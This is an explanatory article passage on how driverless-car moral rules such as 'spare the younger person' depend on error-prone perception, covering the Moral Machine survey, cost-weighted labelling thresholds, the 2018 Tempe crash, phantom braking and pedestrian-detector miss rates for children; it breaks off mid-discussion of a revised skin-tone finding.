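# Moral decision rules that depend on unreliable perception of the people affected

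## What it means for a moral rule to depend on perception

A perception-dependent rule is a moral decision rule whose verdict depends on a system's estimates about the people affected, such as how many there are, how old they are, or whether anyone is there at all. Two examples are "spare the larger group" and "spare the younger person", which often come up in discussions of what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid a crash. The car can only estimate numbers and ages, using software that interprets camera images and radar and laser measurements.

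Suppose the car cannot stop in time and can only steer left or right. The software detects two people on each side, but a third may be standing behind the two on the left, and one of the two on the right is short and could be a child or a small adult. Under "spare the larger group", the car should steer right if the third person exists; otherwise, the rule doesn't settle the choice. Under "spare the younger person", it should steer left if the short person is a child. The software must therefore answer a question of fact before it can apply either rule, and its answer may be wrong. Lazar and Klein (2018), in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, include the child-or-small-adult question among the uncertainties in any real decision, along with whether an impact would kill or only injure and whether a high-speed swerve would work.

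Milder rules of this type, which don't involve choosing victims, already exist in prototype. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a driving system that labels a pedestrian as a child, an adult or a senior and brakes with a different safety margin for each. In simulation, the age-specific margins cut dangerous encounters by 60% for children and 54.5% for seniors, compared with one margin for everybody. Children and seniors, who most need this benefit, lose it when the system mistakes them for adults, because it then applies the adult margin.

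### The chain from sensor to verdict

To reach a verdict about a scene on the street, a system collects sensor data, converts the data into probabilities, turns those into labels or counts, and applies the moral rule. Error can enter at each of these four steps.

Perception begins with sensor data. The prototype of Pu and colleagues uses a single front-view image and a log of the car's and the pedestrian's movements, while many other vehicles combine cameras with radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ultrasound. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), a study of how vehicles might signal their confidence to pedestrians, points out that measurements are noisy and that bad weather degrades them further. Parked vans and other pedestrians can also block the view. Children are harder to detect than adults because they are smaller, and this disadvantage is already present in the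 sensor data before any software processes it.

A trained model then turns the data into probabilities, such as a 90% chance that a shape is a person and a 60% chance that the person is a child. The model can make mistakes because of its training data. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, gives the example of an image classifier whose training pictures contained only red apples, so it may label a green apple a pear. Age is a hard case because, according to Pu and colleagues, several major driving datasets, including nuScenes and Waymo's, have no age labels. The probabilities may also be poorly calibrated, meaning that they are consistently higher or lower than the actual frequencies.

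Next the software converts probabilities into labels or counts. It can label a shape "person" at 55% or at 99%, and the label doesn't preserve the difference. Designers can use confusion costs to make some mistakes weigh more than others, but the software still has to choose a category. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the street. LaCroix recounts that the system had apparently alternated between "vehicle", "person" and "other object". It could not recognise a human with a bicycle as two separate things, and its software did not account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

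The moral rule is applied last, to the output of the earlier steps. Even a good rule, applied without error, will produce a wrong verdict from a wrong label, and it cannot account for uncertainty that the earlier steps have discarded. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a car deciding whether to change lanes. Its software is 90% confident that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and is 98% certain that no other vehicle is in its blind spot. If the 70% assumes that she is really there, the chance of someone running out is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, against a 2% chance that the lane is occupied. If the software replaces each figure with the likelier label, the rule receives only a pedestrian about to run out and an empty lane. Changing lanes may well be right, but the rule would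 receive the same input and return the same answer if the blind spot were only 51% likely to be clear.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A system usually converts a probability to a label by using a threshold, the score above which it treats something as true. A miss is a person the detector fails to report. A false alarm is a report of a person who isn't there. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds, so the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of reported cases that are real. The same terms apply to traits. When a system checks whether a pedestrian is a child, an adult labeled "child" is a false alarm.

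The numbers below are invented for illustration. A detector examines 1,000 patches of roadside, of which 100 contain one person each.

| Threshold | People found | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 294 | 98% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 75 | 25 | 10 | 75% | 88% |

Every row of the table uses the same detector. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 lets it detect 23 people it would otherwise miss, but adds 284 detections of people who aren't there. A better detector would improve the results at every threshold, but someone would still have to choose one.

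False alarms can be hard to eliminate because dangerous and harmless situations sometimes produce nearly the same data. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes a study in which researchers at Virginia Tech fitted ordinary cars with sensors and used thresholds to identify near-crashes. One safe manoeuvre, the "flying pass", often looked exactly like a near-crash in the sensor data. In a flying pass, a driver approaches a stopped queue at speed and swings into a turning lane at the last moment. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to check video of the driver's face for signs of alarm.

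Whether a miss or a false alarm is worse depends on the rule that uses the label. Under "brake for anyone in the road", a miss can kill, while a false alarm usually causes only a needless stop, though a sudden stop on a fast road can also be dangerous. Under "steer away from the larger group", a false alarm can be as bad as a miss, because detecting a person who isn't there on the left can make the car steer into real people on the right. Lowering the threshold for detecting a person is therefore cautious for a braking rule, but not obviously so for a rule that compares groups.

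### The Moral Machine experiment

The best-known evidence about what people want from such rules leaves out the first three steps of the chain. In June 2016 a team led from the MIT Media Lab launched a website that showed visitors a driverless car about to crash and asked them to choose between the outcome of staying on course and the outcome of swerving. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session had thirteen dilemmas, and each outcome involved one to five characters from a cast of twenty, including a boy, a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

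The team varied nine factors, including number and age. For number, the software placed identical groups on both sides and added at least one character to one side. For age, it kept the numbers equal and matched each younger character with an older one of the same sex, such as a boy with a man or a woman with an elderly woman. The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than older ones. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and respondents from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the greater number. The respondents were volunteers who found the site, not a representative sample of any country.

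The most important feature of the design here is a simplification that let respondents take the classification of every character, and every death, as 100% certain. If a drawing showed a girl, the character was a girl, and if it showed three figures, three people were present. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are "technologically unrealistic" and explain that they needed them to keep the project tractable.

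That is a fair reason for a survey, but it limits what anyone can do with the answers. Lazar and Klein ask how a car should weigh a 10% probability of killing a child against a 50% probability of killing a pensioner. If the child's death counts as *w* times as bad as the pensioner's, the two risks are equally bad when 0.10 × *w* = 0.50, or *w* = 5. The car should put the pensioner at risk if *w* is above 5 and the child at risk if it is below 5. The survey cannot be used to find *w*, because its 49 points measure how often people chose the young, not how much worse they thought a young person's death would be. If everyone leaned only slightly towards the child, the result would be even more lopsided.

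Awad and colleagues write in a footnote to the supplementary information that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others and do not suggest that vehicles should discriminate on any of the experiment's classifications. In the article, they present the three strong preferences as material for public discussion and note that the preference for the young conflicts with the German Ethics Commission's 2017 rule against distinctions based on personal features.

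Other uses of the data have been less restrained. LaCroix notes that three of the team's members soon co-wrote a proposal to automate ethical decisions by aggregating votes from the same survey. He objects that this substitutes opinion data for moral facts. More recently, *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) tested language models on the scenarios. Like the original survey, such a test states with certainty who is affected, so even a perfect match with the survey answers would not show what a model would do about a figure with a 60% chance of being a child.

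### Early warnings, and a defence of certainty

Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, raised the problem of perception in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), four years before the survey results appeared. Goodall takes four causes of collisions from the robotics literature (hardware failures, software bugs, perceptual errors and reasoning errors) and notes that a perceptual error may cause a car to misclassify an object on the road. Goodall also considers the idea that a car could simply obey the law, which would require programmers to define words like "obstruction" and "safe" for a machine that can never perceive anything with complete certainty.

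Goodall's other paper of that year describes a car meeting an oncoming bus on a two-lane bridge. Goodall proposes scoring each possible path by multiplying the severity of each outcome by its probability and adding the results, a quantity now usually called expected harm, and notes that confidence in the estimates depends partly on the quality of the sensor data. He then asks whether it matters if the bus is empty or carries one, two or three passengers, and whether they are adults or children. The paper treats these as moral questions, but they are equally questions of perception, because a car facing a bus head-on may not have a good view of who is inside. Goodall deliberately concentrates on vehicles with near-perfect sensing, to forestall the reply that better sensors will eliminate crashes and the ethical questions they raise. This assumption answers that objection well, but it excludes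 existing vehicles, whose sensing is imperfect.

After the survey, Cunneen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Autonomous Vehicles and Avoiding the Trolley (Dilemma)* that trolley-style framings, in which a vehicle must choose whom to kill, have drawn attention away from more pressing issues, including machine perception and classification. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* goes further and rejects such dilemmas as too contrived to inform engineering or policy at all. Even if that is right, perception-dependent rules would still be needed for decisions that involve no dilemma, such as setting the braking margins of Pu and colleagues or choosing how much room to leave a pedestrian on an ordinary street.

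Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, in a 2025 book on regulating self-driving cars, defend the use of cases in which the facts are certain. They argue that the moral issue is not how likely the object ahead is to be a human being, and that realistic detail would only obscure the question under study. In a reply titled *Enter Technico* (2025), Hölzer, a doctoral researcher who also works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, accepts this for philosophy but not for a book that advises regulators. Hölzer says current systems cannot reliably detect age and cannot always determine how many people are present. A prototype by Pu and colleagues, published four months later, does assign age labels, but its headline accuracy (92.3% in 112 simulated scenarios, 87.5% in 24 real ones) is for predicting whether a pedestrian will yield, not for detecting age.

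### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about morality

Paulo and Kirchmair's defence relies on a distinction, sound in itself, between the factual question of whether the figure ahead is a child and the moral question of whether being a child should count for anything. A person can be unsure of either answer while sure of the other. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, examines the view that people should treat both kinds of doubt in roughly the same way. The subject here is only doubt about the facts, which would remain even if everyone agreed that cars must always protect the young.

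Factual doubt still affects what a rule can mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. In a fact-relative sense, which depends on how things really are, she ought to prescribe the cure. In an evidence-relative sense, which depends on what she has reason to believe, she ought to prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. The encyclopedia assigns a value of 100 to a cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. At even odds, B and C are each worth 0 on average, and A is worth 90.

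A car that picks the most likely label and then applies its rule is meant to take the action most likely to be right in the fact-relative sense. Jackson's case shows why that can be a poor policy. If there is a 45% chance that the short figure is a child, "adult" is the more likely label, and the car acts as if there were no chance of a child. However firmly people believe in "spare the younger person", it is therefore an incomplete instruction for a machine until it also specifies what to do when it is unclear who is younger.

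The same problem arises outside driving. A chatbot with stricter rules for minors has to infer from users' messages whether they are minors. An online age check may estimate a user's age from a photograph of their face and compare it with a legal limit, so errors can shut out adults or let in children. A rule that a weapon system must not fire near civilians protects only the civilians the system detects. Goodall describes an early military tool, the "Metric of Evil", which the US Army funded to compare the morality of two battlefield actions. It adds up the evil of each consequence, using high and low estimates and confidence intervals, with weights tuned to the judgment of an expert panel. The total therefore reflects some uncertainty, but it leaves out any civilian whom nobody has noticed.

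## How probabilities are turned into perceived people

A driving system makes a value judgement when its software converts probabilities into labels, before any explicit moral rule runs. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) showed this for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, building or person. A neural network gives each pixel a probability for every class, and a separate rule then picks one class. By far the most common rule picks the most probable class. The team, from the University of Wuppertal and Volkswagen, argues that this apparently neutral choice already implies a judgement about how bad it is to mistake a person for the road.

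### Choosing the cheapest label

The usual rule is a special case of a more general one. A designer first assigns a confusion cost to every possible mistake, written c(predicted class, actual class), and a cost of zero to every correct label. For each label it could choose, the software multiplies each cost by the probability of the actual class in question and adds up the results. With N classes, the expected cost of choosing label k is

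c(k, 1) × p(1) + c(k, 2) × p(2) + … + c(k, N) × p(N)

and the software chooses the label with the lowest total. Only the ratios between costs matter. Multiplying every cost by ten multiplies every total by ten, and the same label stays cheapest.

Suppose every mistake carries the same loss, λ. Label k is wrong if the pixel belongs to another class, which has probability 1 − p(k), so its expected loss is λ × (1 − p(k)). This is lowest for the class with the highest p(k). Picking the most probable class therefore amounts to treating all confusions as equally bad, so mistaking a person for road counts no more than mistaking road for a person, or a tree for a building.

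*What Should AI See?*, a follow-up by Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), gives an example in which unequal penalties for errors change the label. A network gives part of an image a 60% chance of being street and a 40% chance of being a dog. The penalty is 2 for mistaking a dog for street and 1 for mistaking street for a dog. The expected penalty is then 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for the label "street" and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for "dog", so the software applies the label "dog" although street is more probable.

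With only two classes, the rule reduces to a threshold. Let p be the probability that a patch shows a person, and assign a loss of 1 to a false alarm and a loss of *c* to a missed person. Choosing "road" has an expected loss of *c* × p, and choosing "person" has an expected loss of 1 − p. "Person" has the lower expected loss when 1 − p < *c* × p, or p > 1/(1 + *c*). If a missed person is as bad as a false alarm (*c* = 1), the threshold is 0.5. At *c* = 10 it is about 0.09, and at *c* = 100 it is about 0.01, so the software reports a person even when the probability is only 1%.

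By the same formula, a threshold of *t* implies that missing a person is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm, provided that the network's probabilities are accurate. An engineer who sets the threshold at 0.8 to get rid of nuisance alarms has, perhaps without noticing, treated missing a person as only a quarter as bad as a false alarm.

Another textbook rule, maximum likelihood, instead gives a mistake more weight the rarer the actual class is in the training data. People take up far fewer pixels than road does, so this rule misses fewer people but raises many more false alarms. However, rarity is a poor guide to moral importance, and the rule gives the same boost to any other rare class.

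### One network, three sets of costs

To measure the effect, Chan and colleagues ran a trained DeepLabv3+ network on Cityscapes, a public collection of photographs of European streets, and changed only the penalties for each kind of mistake. They grouped the 19 Cityscapes classes into six and wrote two opposed sets of penalties, ranging from 1 to 1,000. The "altruistic" set gave the highest penalty to overlooking a person. The "egoistic" set put the car's passenger first, so it gave the highest penalty to overlooking fixed obstacles such as buildings, and a penalty of only 10 to labelling a person as road.

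The table gives their results for people in the street region ahead of the car. The last two columns restate the percentages as counts per 1,000 pixels that really show a person.

| Costs | Recall | Precision | Missed pixels | False "person" pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 94.98% | 89.87% | 50 | 107 |
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 2 | 1,429 |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 299 | 46 |

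Switching from equal to altruistic costs recovered 48 missed pixels that showed people, but falsely labeled more than 1,300 additional pixels as people. Switching from equal to egoistic costs removed 61 false pixels but missed another 249 that showed people. On the sidewalk, egoistic costs reduced recall to 54.81%, so the software missed almost half of the pixels that showed people there.

Missing some pixels of a person does not necessarily mean missing the person. With equal costs, the network mostly overlooked small visible parts of people who were standing behind cars or around corners. Chan and colleagues chose their numbers ad hoc and did not mean them as accurate representations of altruism or egoism. The experiment does establish the size of the effect, since the share of person pixels that the software missed ranged from 0.2% to 30% with the same photographs and the same probabilities.

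### Asking the public to set the costs

If the costs are a value judgement, the public might have a claim to set them. Between June 2019 and November 2020, Chan and colleagues ran an online survey in which 520 people made 5,045 proposals for these costs. Each participant was randomly assigned to answer either as a passenger in the self-driving car or as someone outside it. Participants then saw a street photograph with one thing highlighted, such as a person, and rated how bad it would be for the software to mistake it for each of five other categories. They used a seven-step scale from 1 (as bad as confusing a car with a bus) to 1,000,000.

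Outsiders assigned an average cost of about 320,000 to mistaking a person for drivable road, while passengers assigned about 55,000. The average was about 450,000 for women and 40,000 for men. When the team randomly shuffled the answers between passengers and outsiders, 0.52% of the shuffles produced a larger overall difference than the real one. None of a million shuffles between women and men did.

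The team then used each group's average costs to label the Cityscapes photographs and counted the people whom the software overlooked within the braking distances assumed for 50 and 30 km/h. A person counted as overlooked if the software found at most half of their pixels.

| Source of the costs | Overlooked within 46.5 m | Overlooked within 20.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 745 | 90 |
| Outsiders | 607 | 82 |
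| Women | 599 | 81 |
| Men | 550 | 79 |
| Passengers | 534 | 77 |

Every group's costs gave better results than equal costs. With the passengers' costs, the software missed 211 fewer people in the larger zone, while its precision for people fell only from 88.2% to 85.0%.

Outsiders set higher penalties for overlooking a person than passengers did, and women set higher ones than men, yet their penalties led the software to overlook more people. This happened because only the ratio between the two penalties matters, and outsiders and women had also set higher penalties for the opposite mistake, taking something else for a person. Suppose one respondent sets a penalty of 100,000 for a missed person and 1,000 for a false alarm, and another sets 50,000 and 100. The first appears to care more about pedestrians, but the ratio is 100 for the first and 500 for the second, so the second respondent's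 software reports a person at a lower probability.

Respondents who wanted more caution got less of it, which counts heavily against using such answers directly. Chan and colleagues think participants probably didn't foresee this, and suggest that a future survey should also show participants which people would be overlooked under their answers. Participants found the task hard, and those in the outsider group had to imagine standing in the street while looking at photographs taken from inside a car.

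In the paper, commenters from the car industry call the approach a possible candidate for designing perception systems because it found more pedestrians with a small increase in false alarms. They add that safety is a property of the whole vehicle. Software that plans the car's path may compensate for some perception errors, so a manufacturer would have to test any set of costs in the complete system.

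### Changing labels and the Tempe crash

Both studies used single photographs. Driving software also uses labels to predict where things will go, so a wrong label can be dangerous even when the system has detected something. This happened in the 2018 crash in Tempe that killed Elaine Herzberg. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

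Uber's software assigned likely goals to objects according to their labels. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. To predict a path, the software combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). It discarded that history whenever the label changed.

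| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
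| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Herzberg was walking across the road, a path that is not in the table. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian and did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Higher confusion costs for people might have produced that label in some frames, but would not necessarily have saved her. Uber's software gave pedestrians no explicit goal away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing only from their observed movement, and only while the "pedestrian" label persisted. Each time the label changed, the software would have lost that movement history. The cost-based rule of Chan and colleagues does not address this failure because it treats each image separately.

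A second judgement about errors affected the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard, because the company worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, in which the car covered about 19 metres, the software was to check the hazard or the human operator was to take over. Even when the delay began, avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than Uber's limits allowed, and the software was not designed to brake hard merely to soften an impact. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

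The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, assuming ideal sensors and testing 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

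After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and to brake without the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation, the newer software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

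### Cost-sensitive perception in 2025 and 2026

Choosing the most probable class is still the default, despite the criticism. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026), a thesis that covers image segmentation, presents it as the ordinary decision rule, alongside the cost-based rule. Other researchers have applied the costs earlier, when training the model.

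Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, object that standard training and benchmarks treat all perception errors equally. Placing a truck too far away, for example, is more dangerous than placing it too near. They therefore gave extra weight in training to the parts of an object closest to the car. Adding this to the driving model SparseDrive cut its collision rate by nearly 30%. Because many measures of an error's criticality still concern encounters between vehicles, *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes one for pedestrians and cyclists.

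The penalties assigned to different errors matter less when the model is better. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) compares ordinary training with training that penalises missing a severe failure more heavily. The heavier penalty raised recall of severe failures from 85.1% to 98.5% for the weakest model and from 99.8% to 100% for the strongest. A model whose predictions are nearly always confident and correct leaves few doubtful cases in which the penalties could change the decision. Detection of pedestrians at night or half hidden behind parked cars is likely to remain doubtful for longer.

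Some designers now state openly which error they prefer. *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes a braking system built on a golf cart. Radar locates an object, and a camera then checks only whether something solid is there, without trying to tell a person from a bicycle or a box. This removes the kind of relabelling that occurred in Tempe, but the system still needs a threshold for deciding that an obstacle is present. In 317 hand-labelled images, the threshold that best balanced the two errors missed 29 obstacles and raised 24 false alarms. The team chose a lower one that missed 1 and raised 80. Accepting 56 more false alarms to avoid 28 misses is worthwhile if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. But about half of these images contained an obstacle, and where obstacles are rarer, avoiding each miss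 would mean accepting more false alarms. In staged tests the cart braked for all 33 real threats, and also in all three tests in which braking was unnecessary.

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (November 2026) describes an entry in a simulated driving competition. In replayed drives, an early setting of its brake reacted at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but also braked in 29 of 46 drives where nothing was wrong, mostly because of cars parked at the kerb. The competition's scoring favours such caution because a car keeps its score for a scene when another vehicle hits it from behind. A benchmark's scoring can therefore dictate how its competitors weigh missed hazards against false alarms.

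By contrast, the brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) errs toward braking too little. In simulated crossings, it braked needlessly in only 1.12% of harmless cases but failed to brake in 8,387 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, or almost a quarter. The brake is a last-resort backup, and its designers expect the main driving system to deal with most hazards first. The same miss rate would be alarming in a car's only safety system. How heavily a miss should count thus depends partly on what else in the vehicle might prevent the collision.

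### Phantom braking

False alarms can injure people too, so penalizing missed people very heavily and tolerating the false alarms carries its own risk. A car may brake suddenly for an obstacle that isn't there, which drivers call phantom braking, and a vehicle behind may be unable to stop.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has investigated several cases, including one involving Zoox, which makes self-driving vehicles. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists, so braking meant to protect people outside the car had endangered some of them. Zoox conceded that its software may have reacted too cautiously, and issued a recall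 and an update.

Larger fleets produce more reports of possible braking defects. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks and lists 24 reports of crashes, 13 of alleged injuries and one involving a fatality. Carrier Management (2024) described an investigation of about 3 million Hondas, with reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related to unexpected braking. NHTSA had not established the cause of each crash.

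Phantom braking is sometimes less harmful. In June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of 695,000 Teslas without requiring any action. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency's report, counts about 25,900 reports and no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator.

These cases suggest that the harm from a false alarm depends on how hard the car brakes, how fast it is going and who is behind it. On an empty street a needless stop may do almost no harm, which could justify *c* = 1,000 and braking at a 0.1% chance of a person. With a motorcyclist close behind, *c* might be nearer 10, and the threshold about 9%. A fixed table of misclassification penalties cannot account for this difference, because each penalty depends only on what the software mistakes for what. One remedy is to pass the probabilities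 on and weigh the harms when choosing an action.

Frequent braking also does not prove that a system errs on the side of safety. *HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) tested three driving programs in a simulator with realistically moving pedestrians. The programs braked unnecessarily in up to 33% of cases and still had as many as 7.43 collisions per kilometre.

Chan and colleagues don't say in either study which set of costs is correct. They point out that ethical theories disagree and that official principles don't include the numbers. The German Ethics Commission, for example, gives the protection of individuals precedence over utilitarian considerations. They note that a strict reading of this could mean that software must never mistake a human for anything else. But as *c* grows without limit, the threshold 1/(1 + *c*) falls to zero. The software would then report a person wherever the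 probability was above zero, and the car could hardly move.

Their refusal is reasonable, since the right figure depends on the road, the speed and the rest of the vehicle as well as on moral views. A manufacturer whose car acts on labels can't avoid choosing, because keeping the default means choosing equal costs. Chan and colleagues argue that a frequent criticism of trolley problems, that such dilemmas almost never happen, doesn't apply to confusion costs, because the software needs a decision rule before it can label anything.

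## Who pedestrian detectors miss

Confusion costs are the same for every missed person, but detectors miss some people far more often than others. A difference in miss rate between groups is called a detection disparity, and the best-documented one is between children and adults. Eight detectors tested on street photographs missed an average of 44% of the children and 24% of the adults. A rule that protects the young can't help a child the detector misses, and a rule that counts people will tend to undercount a group that includes children.

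### The first audits

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) is an early audit from Oxford. It used the INRIA Person Dataset, a standard collection of photographs of people in urban scenes. Brandão labelled the people in the test images as child or adult and as male or female, then scored the published results of 33 detection methods separately for each group. Twenty-seven of the methods missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 best. Across those 24, the miss rate for children averaged 1.4 times the rate for adults, a difference of about 7 percentage points. The differences between men and women were small and not statistically significant.

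The test images contained 589 people, only about 40 (7%) of them children. None of the photographs were taken from a car, and Brandão alone labelled them. Only two of the methods were deep neural networks, which have since become the dominant technique in the field.

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) examined whether pedestrian detection varied with skin tone in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. Paid online workers and the researchers sorted pedestrians into a lighter and a darker group, using a scale that doctors devised to predict sunburn. The researchers left out pedestrians smaller than 10,000 pixels because labellers often disagreed about their skin tone. Average precision, a score that combines recall and precision across many thresholds, was 4 to 10% lower for the darker-skinned group, and neither the time of day nor objects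 blocking the view explained the difference.

The images used for scoring contained only 100 darker-skinned people. The team calculated that the score for that group could be off by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that confirming a gap of 0.05 would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians. The gap recurred across several models and training settings, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the result is still only suggestive.

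### Eight detectors and four datasets

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) then ran a much larger audit, *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, which a journal published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They aimed to overcome the limits of earlier work. Brandão had covered mostly older techniques, Wilson's team had used a single dataset, and Kogure and colleagues, who studied age in 2022, had used one detection method and a small dataset.

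Li and colleagues tested eight pretrained neural networks, four of them general detectors that also find cars and traffic lights, and four specialised in pedestrians. The 8,311 images came from cameras on vehicles in Europe and the United States, by day and by night. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian's age group and gender, and a third helped settle disagreements. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children.

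A detector draws a box around each person it reports. The team counted a person as found if the area shared by that box and the correct one was more than 50% of the total area the two boxes covered. They then used a two-proportion z-test to check whether a difference between groups was larger than chance would plausibly produce.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) | Ratio |
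|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

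All eight gaps were statistically significant. When the team split the results by dataset, children had the higher miss rate in all 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and the difference was significant in 30. With 591 children, the sampling error on a single detector's miss rate is about 4 points either way, which is too small to explain gaps of this size.

The table also shows why the gap alone is a bad basis for choosing a detector. CSP has the smallest gap of the eight, which makes it the fairest by that measure, but it misses 50.4% of children. Faster R-CNN misses children five times as often as adults, yet it misses only 26.1% of children. Brandão found the same problem in 2019, when the best detector missed children at almost twice the adult rate but still found more of them than the runner-up did. A manufacturer worried about children should consider how many children a detector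 misses before considering the gap.

### Night, rain and gender

The eight detectors missed an average of 41.25% of children and 18.80% of adults by day, and 63.20% and 37.72% at night. Li and colleagues conclude that low light amplifies the bias against children, because the gap grew from 22.45 to 25.48 points. That conclusion is shaky, because the ratio between the two miss rates fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The night-time figures also come from only about 70 children, so a single detector's rate could easily be off by 11 points, much more than the 3-point change in the gap. The high miss rate for children at night is harder to dismiss, since even the best detectors missed a third of them.

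The results for rain come from even less data. The detectors missed 50.63% of children and 29.05% of adults in the rain, but every detector's miss rate for children is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rain data included only about 20 children.

Gender made almost no difference by day, when the detectors missed 17.24% of men and 17.32% of women. At night they missed 33.20% of men and 36.57% of women. All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. Low-contrast images showed a similar tendency. Over the whole collection the difference was 1.19 percentage points and not statistically significant, so someone who looked only at the overall average would overlook the nighttime gap. The cause of that gap is unclear.

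### The skin-tone result and its revision

The study first became known for a different finding, about skin tone. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), a press release about the first version, reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians than for darker-skinned ones. The preprint's figure was 7.52 percentage points. The release said a major cause was that the training images show more light-skinned than dark-skinned people. Articles such as *Children and people with darker skin face higher street risks* repeated the result.

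The later version no longer contains it. In that version, the detectors miss an average of 30.15% of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.71% of dark-skinned pedestrians, a difference of 0.44 percentage points.

Both versions break the results down by weather, and the figures for dry weather reveal where the change came from.

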